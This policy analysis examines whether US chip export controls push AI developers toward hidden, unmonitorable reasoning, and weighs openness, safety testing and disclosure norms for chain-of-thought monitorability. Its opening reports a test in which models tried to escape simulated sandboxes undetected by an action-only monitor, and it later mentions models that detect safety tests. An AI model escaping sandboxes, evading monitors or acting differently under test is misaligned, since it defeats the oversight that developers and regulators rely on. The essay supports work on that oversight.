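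A further experiment suggests what oversight would be like without readable reasoning. Models tried to escape simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their chains of thought. In the weakest sandboxes, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded undetected, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The institute tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off.

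UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be drawing similar conclusions. draganover observes that both are discussing how to move beyond monitoring chains of thought.

### How much can the comparison prove?

Outsiders know much more about the Chinese models than the American ones. If DeepSeek had replaced its models' written reasoning with vectors, anyone who downloaded the weights would have found out. Google or Anthropic could make the same change in a closed model, and the public might learn of it only from a leak. Opaque methods are therefore more likely to go unnoticed in America than in China, and the comparison may understate how far American developers have moved from readable reasoning.

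ByteDance is an exception that counts against this argument. It has published research on looped models, and it keeps the models behind its popular Doubao chatbot closed. If any large Chinese developer already uses looping in a flagship model, ByteDance is a good candidate. But it also rents a great deal of computing power abroad, and if the argument is right, the developers with the worst shortages should move furthest from readable reasoning.

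The sample is tiny. If one of ten leading developers, five American and five Chinese, adopted an opaque design for reasons unrelated to chips, there would be a 50% chance that it was American. Astra alone therefore can't establish that American developers are more inclined to give up readable reasoning. It is more useful to note that several Chinese developers, all with a strong reason to save compute, have kept building models that write out their reasoning.

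Time lags further weaken the comparison. *DeepSeek-V4* estimated in April 2026 that its model trailed the best American models by three to six months. V4-Pro is therefore best compared with American models from around the turn of the year, which also reasoned in text, as far as outsiders know. The two groups look about the same when matched by capability instead of date. This still counts against the claim, which requires Chinese developers to have moved further from readable reasoning, but less strongly than a direct comparison between V4-Pro and Astra would suggest.

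Copying by American companies, which could hide an effect of the controls, seems less of a problem here because the method traces back to Google rather than to a laboratory short of chips. The reporting on Astra pointed to the 2025 paper on the looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, by researchers in Germany and the United States. Korbak and colleagues had already cited that paper as a possible threat to readable reasoning.

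Copying in the other direction is more likely. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra's own readability than that other companies might adopt looping and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, made the same point to Pachocki. Looping would suit a Chinese laboratory better than Coconut does, because it can reduce training compute instead of adding to it. A saving of 7% to 18% is equivalent to having 7% to 22% more chips.

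No Chinese flagship model is ahead in opaque methods so far, which is evidence against the controls having a strong effect on readability. If the chance of seeing this were 30% with a strong effect and 85% without one, someone who began at even odds should lower their probability of a strong effect to about 26%. The 30% and 85% are guesses, and someone who expects a long delay before the controls change developers' methods would raise the 30%. The comparison also can't rule out a small effect, such as slightly heavier length penalties, because nobody has the matched data needed to detect it.

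If Chinese developers follow Astra after their usual lag of three to six months, their looped flagship models should appear between December 2026 and March 2027, just as the new rule on rented chips starts to constrain them. It would then be hard to tell whether they were imitating Astra or responding to a shortage of chips. Evidence for scarcity would have to be more specific, such as a Chinese model that loops many more times than its American counterparts, or a technical report that attributes the design to a lack of chips.

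## Do the controls help or harm oversight by other routes?

A chip shortage raises the scarcity value of compute, which is λ in the inequality for when a developer switches to hidden reasoning. The controls could also change R, the value a developer places on readable reasoning. In the earlier example, a shortage doubled the saving from switching to $8 million, which exceeded the $6 million cost of engineering and lost readability. The developer would still have kept the written reasoning if R had also risen by more than $2 million. R depends on who can see the model, how much safety work the developer does, how much pressure it faces from rivals and what other developers have agreed to do, all of which the controls may affect.

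### Openness

A lab with few chips struggles to serve users while it trains its next model. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, gives this as one reason Chinese start-ups publish their weights. Other companies can then run the model on their own chips, and the lab still gets the attention that brings in investors and staff.

The statistical evidence that the controls encouraged openness is weaker than it looks. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers copied many more language-model projects around American policy events, but they inferred each developer's country from the time of day. They counted any copy made before 18:00 as Chinese and any later one as American. If the times are in UTC, as GitHub's records normally are, the "Chinese" group includes copies made during the whole European working day and the morning in New York. One of the four policy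 events was the CHIPS and Science Act, which mainly subsidises American chipmaking. The study also measured how often developers copied projects, not how often they published models.

China also favoured openness before the controls. Webster traces the official phrase "open source and openness" to a 2017 plan. The controls probably strengthened an existing policy.

Open weights let outsiders read a model's full reasoning and examine its internals. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, points out that they also let anyone remove the model's safeguards. A company that downloads a model can also make its reasoning less readable by training it to write less. Open weights make monitoring harder too, because when a hundred companies host a model, its developer can't watch for misconduct in their systems, and each host has to decide whether to pay for a monitor.

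Open weights probably raise R a little, because the public would soon notice a switch to vectors and customers who run the model themselves would find the new version harder to debug. But open weights also make the chain of thought public, which may tempt developers to tidy it so that it reads better. The tidied text would be easy to read but less useful to a monitor. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend publishing raw reasoning because of this risk.

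It is unclear how long the openness will last. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models proprietary, but Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 two months later. DeepSeek intends to keep publishing its weights, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Webster thinks the Chinese government hasn't decided how to balance openness against control. The US government could also reduce the benefit by banning Chinese open models. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, expects a new debate about such a ban now that Jensen Huang has resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, which had been a leading defender of the models.

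### Secrecy

China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, in 2022. Pilz and colleagues think the cause probably predates the AI chip controls. In the years before, Chinese announcements of new supercomputers had often led the United States to add the companies and computing centres involved to its export blacklist. The later chip rules may have made owners even more secretive, particularly those with smuggled chips.

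Yet the secrecy hasn't hidden much more of China's total computing power. Pilz and colleagues' data set covered 14% of an outside estimate of that total in 2020, 10% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. They know much less about which chips the machines contain. Their data include only about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and Chinese announcements often leave out the type of chip.

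Secrecy about chips matters more for checking how a developer trained a model than for reading the model's chain of thought, which doesn't require knowing the chips. An auditor who wants to know whether a company penalised long reasoning, or tested a looped prototype, may need training records that also show which chips the company used. A developer with banned chips has a strong reason to withhold those records. Anthropic cites government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips.

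Secrecy therefore lowers R mainly for developers with closed models, because outsiders are less likely to find out if those developers give up readable reasoning. If a developer publishes its weights, outsiders can see the model's design even when the developer hides information about its data centres.

### Safety testing

A developer short of chips might cut safety work first. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests of whether its models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

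The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a comparison with companies that the controls don't restrict. Seven experts scored nine developers out of 4.3, using evidence collected up to June 2026.

| Developer | Do US controls limit its chips? | Overall score | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | No | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | No | 2.01 | C+ |
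| Meta | No | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Yes | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | D− |
| DeepSeek | Yes | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F |

The three Chinese companies average 0.74 and the five American ones 1.78, but chips are a poor explanation for the gap. xAI had 200,000 Nvidia chips in a single data centre by March 2025 and still scored below Z.ai and Alibaba. Alibaba, which has its own cloud business, scored no higher than Z.ai, a much smaller company. Mistral came last even though it faces no embargo. Disclosure also raises a company's score, and Z.ai was the only company in the bottom five to answer the institute's survey.

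Some test results for Chinese models don't name the company. CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, released evaluations of 15 models from three companies in July 2025. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT's tests have found high risks, but most of the reported results are anonymised. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that CAICT published its first full results for coding models in November 2025. The count of three of 13 laboratories therefore understates how much testing Chinese models get, though anonymous results put little pressure on any one developer.

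Basic tests also take too little compute for a shortage to explain their absence. Suppose a developer runs DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 100,000 test questions and the model writes 10,000 tokens on each. At about 98 billion operations per token, the testing takes roughly 10^20 operations, or 0.001% of the model's pretraining compute. Even a hundred times as much testing would take only 0.1%. Such tests depend more on staff time and on managers who want the results than on compute. Clement Neo of Neo Research gives a similar explanation in The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, saying that Western laboratories have invested heavily in alignment research while Chinese ones have concentrated on capability benchmarks.

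Other safety work is more exposed to a shortage. Interpretability researchers may have to train extra copies of a large model, as Anthropic did to translate activations into text. Routine monitoring uses serving chips every day. If a monitor a tenth of the model's size reads every token the model writes, it adds about 10% to the arithmetic. A developer that can't spare that compute gets less value from readable reasoning, because most of it goes unread. A shortage of serving chips could therefore lower R and raise λ, both of which favour hidden reasoning.

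### A secure lead or a harder rivalry?

Anthropic argues that tight controls make AI safer by preventing a close race. If Chinese models are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products before they have tested them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic thinks that closing the loopholes in the controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. (Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would also gain commercially.)

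On this view a larger lead raises R for American companies, which could give up some performance for readability without falling behind. There is some evidence that rivals influence companies in this way. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, and that some made their new pledges depend on what competitors do.

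But most of an American AI company's strongest competitors are also American. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose monitorability had fallen substantially, the best Chinese models were probably several months behind. OpenAI still faced competition from Anthropic and Google, and extending its lead over DeepSeek to two years would not change that unless the American companies also agreed to slow down.

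A long lead would affect Chinese models more directly. If their base models fell 12 months behind, the trend Ward and colleagues measured implies they could do tasks of about 1.5 minutes without written reasoning, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. At 24 months behind, the figure would be about 0.8 minutes. The models would therefore have to write out more of their reasoning. Their developers might also feel more pressure to catch up, and so care less about keeping that reasoning readable, which would lower R.

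Critics of the controls expect them to intensify the rivalry. MacCarthy argues that the controls only help Beijing's push for self-sufficiency, because China's leaders would rather use weaker chips for a time than depend permanently on the United States. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the latest chip curbs among the threats to a fragile détente. If the two governments stop talking, neither can expect the other's companies to keep a burdensome safety norm, and R falls in both countries.

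The talks have continued so far. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. They also agreed to a formal dialogue that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips and remote access. Three days later the two presidents met in Shenzhen and, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent as saying that competition over the technology would not affect this agreement.

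This is decent evidence that new controls don't automatically end cooperation, but weak evidence that the two countries could agree to keep AI reasoning readable. Keeping a human in charge of a missile launch costs an AI company nothing, whereas keeping written reasoning may cost it millions of dollars or make its models perform worse. The dialogue could still lead to such an agreement. Bessent said it would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

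Neither side of this debate has measured any effect on how models reason. The size of a national lead probably affects R less than competition among companies in the same country does, and the chip controls don't address that competition.

### Asking developers to keep reasoning readable

A developer that gives up savings to keep its models' reasoning readable is at a disadvantage to any rival that doesn't. A shared norm would reduce that disadvantage. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, proposed one in January 2026. Under it, developers would favor architectures that need written reasoning, publish monitorability evaluations, and use the scores when they choose algorithms, data and designs. A developer might, for example, reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its chain of thought much less legible.

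The Forum says its advice on architecture applies "all else equal" and that other considerations may override it. But nobody would want hidden reasoning unless it saved compute or improved scores. A developer therefore needs to know how much saving justifies the loss of visible reasoning, and the Forum gives no figure. OpenAI released Astra about eight months later and could argue that it had followed the advice.

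Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls for companies to regularly report the opaque serial depth of all their near-frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier. The reports would cover internal prototypes, so that researchers could study a new design before a company had built its products around it.

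An outside evaluator would verify the figures without having to see the architecture. Redwood thinks it could be enough to interview employees and give them a way to report false statements to the evaluator. To protect trade secrets further, a company could state its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's.

For a fair comparison, the company would have to calculate both depths by the same method. Suppose its own model has a depth of 14,400 and the open model is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a raw depth of 16,000. The company could report a ratio of 0.9. But about a quarter of V4-Pro's raw depth comes from the many tiny steps that balance its mixing table. If the company leaves such steps out of its own model's depth, it has to leave them out of V4-Pro's too, which lowers V4-Pro's depth to 12,000 and raises the ratio to 1.2.

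Redwood also suggests a test that doesn't depend on counting operations. A company would measure how much a new design improves a model overall, and how much it improves the model's results without written reasoning. If the results without written reasoning improve far more than past trends would predict from the overall improvement, the design probably adds hidden reasoning.

Finally, each company would publish a policy on how it trades performance against monitorability, and information such as the rough share of its research compute devoted to designs that allow more hidden reasoning. This would amount to disclosing R, or at least its order of magnitude. Having published such a policy would also make it more embarrassing for a company to abandon readable reasoning quietly.

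### Could Chinese developers join?

Chinese developers of open models could immediately meet much of Redwood's first request for the models they have released. Anyone can calculate the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3 from the published design, and Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood have already examined both models. Outsiders can also run their own monitorability tests on them. American companies would have to disclose more than they do now, so Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask them to go first.

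Open weights allow only partial verification. Outsiders can't use them to inspect a developer's unreleased prototypes, and the developer could serve its customers a different version from the one it published. The weights also don't show how heavily the developer penalised long reasoning in training, or whether it distilled the model from one that reasons in hidden states. ByteDance keeps its main models closed, so it would need the same kind of verification as OpenAI.

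Redwood's method of verification may not work well in China because it relies on employees who feel free to contradict their employer to an outside evaluator. The Future of Life Institute urges Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Z.ai, to set up and publicise a whistleblower policy. An engineer who passed information about a strategic technology to a foreign organisation could also face legal trouble. A Chinese evaluator would be a more realistic choice if foreigners trusted its results.

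There is some official interest in AI safety in China. AI Safety in China reported that Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Lab and chairs a Chinese standards group on AI safety, called in March 2026 for exploring how countries could recognise each other's evaluation results. The lab has published a risk framework and tests of frontier risks. MacCarthy notes that a committee affiliated with China's internet regulator recently released a report on frontier AI that uses Western-style terms and threat assessments. In a speech in July, President Xi Jinping called for better measures against loss of control.

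Voluntary safety promises have a poor record. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, though it calls compliance patchy worldwide. DeepSeek did not join a second round of domestic commitments. A norm that outsiders can check from published weights would require less trust than those promises.

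Tighter controls could also push Chinese models out of the scheme. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best American models, which is just inside Redwood's six-month limit. If the American lead grew to 12 to 24 months, American companies would have no Chinese near-frontier models to compare themselves with, and Chinese laboratories could experiment with hidden reasoning outside the reporting rules. Models that far behind might be less dangerous, but other developers could still copy their methods.

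### Training chips or serving chips?

A shortage of training compute favours written reasoning, while a shortage of serving compute favours shorter or hidden reasoning. An official who cared only about readability would therefore restrict training compute and leave serving compute alone. This is partly possible because a chip can be slow at arithmetic but good at serving, as the H20 was. Pilz and colleagues recommend judging training capability by operations per second and serving capability by memory bandwidth. Rules could set a strict limit on operations per second and a looser one on bandwidth, roughly as American rules did from October 2023 to April 2025.

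There are good reasons not to design the controls around this benefit for oversight. In reinforcement learning, serving chips produce the attempts that a model learns from, so looser limits on bandwidth would help Chinese laboratories train models as well as serve them. Anthropic also counts the wide use of AI in an economy and its security services as part of the competition, and that use depends on serving chips. The case for the benefit rests on economic reasoning and a few small experiments.

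Looser limits might also make Chinese models less open. If start-ups publish weights partly because they can't serve enough users themselves, having more chips to serve users would give them a reason to keep their best models closed and charge for access. Asia Society reports that demand from abroad already drives the growth of Chinese laboratories. The models would then write longer chains of thought, but people outside the laboratories would lose access to them.

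China might not buy the chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best chip they can buy under licence, as they tried to build up their own supply. If Beijing discourages imports, American officials can more easily worsen a shortage of serving compute than relieve it.

As MacCarthy describes them, none of the bills before Congress addresses how models reason. One would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, another would require companies to track where their chips go, and a third would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. The third could have the greatest effect over time on how readable models' reasoning is, because without that equipment Chinese factories would also struggle to make the memory needed by chips that run models.

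Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposes supplementing hardware controls with measures such as compute thresholds that would limit the training of powerful models, and rules on who may query advanced models and how much. The thresholds would restrict training compute, the kind whose scarcity harms readability least. Limits on queries would make distillation harder, so Chinese developers would copy fewer of American models' habits, whether clear or obscure.

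Licences could support oversight more directly. Since November, suppliers have needed one to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power from abroad. The Commerce Department could in principle grant it only if the customer reports the opaque serial depth of the models it trains with that computing power. This condition would be easier to enforce on rented chips than on exported ones, because the supplier can cut off a customer that breaks it. DeepSeek and Moonshot already publish almost everything they would have to report, but a company with closed models would have to reveal more. The Chinese government might also forbid any of these companies to report to an American agency.
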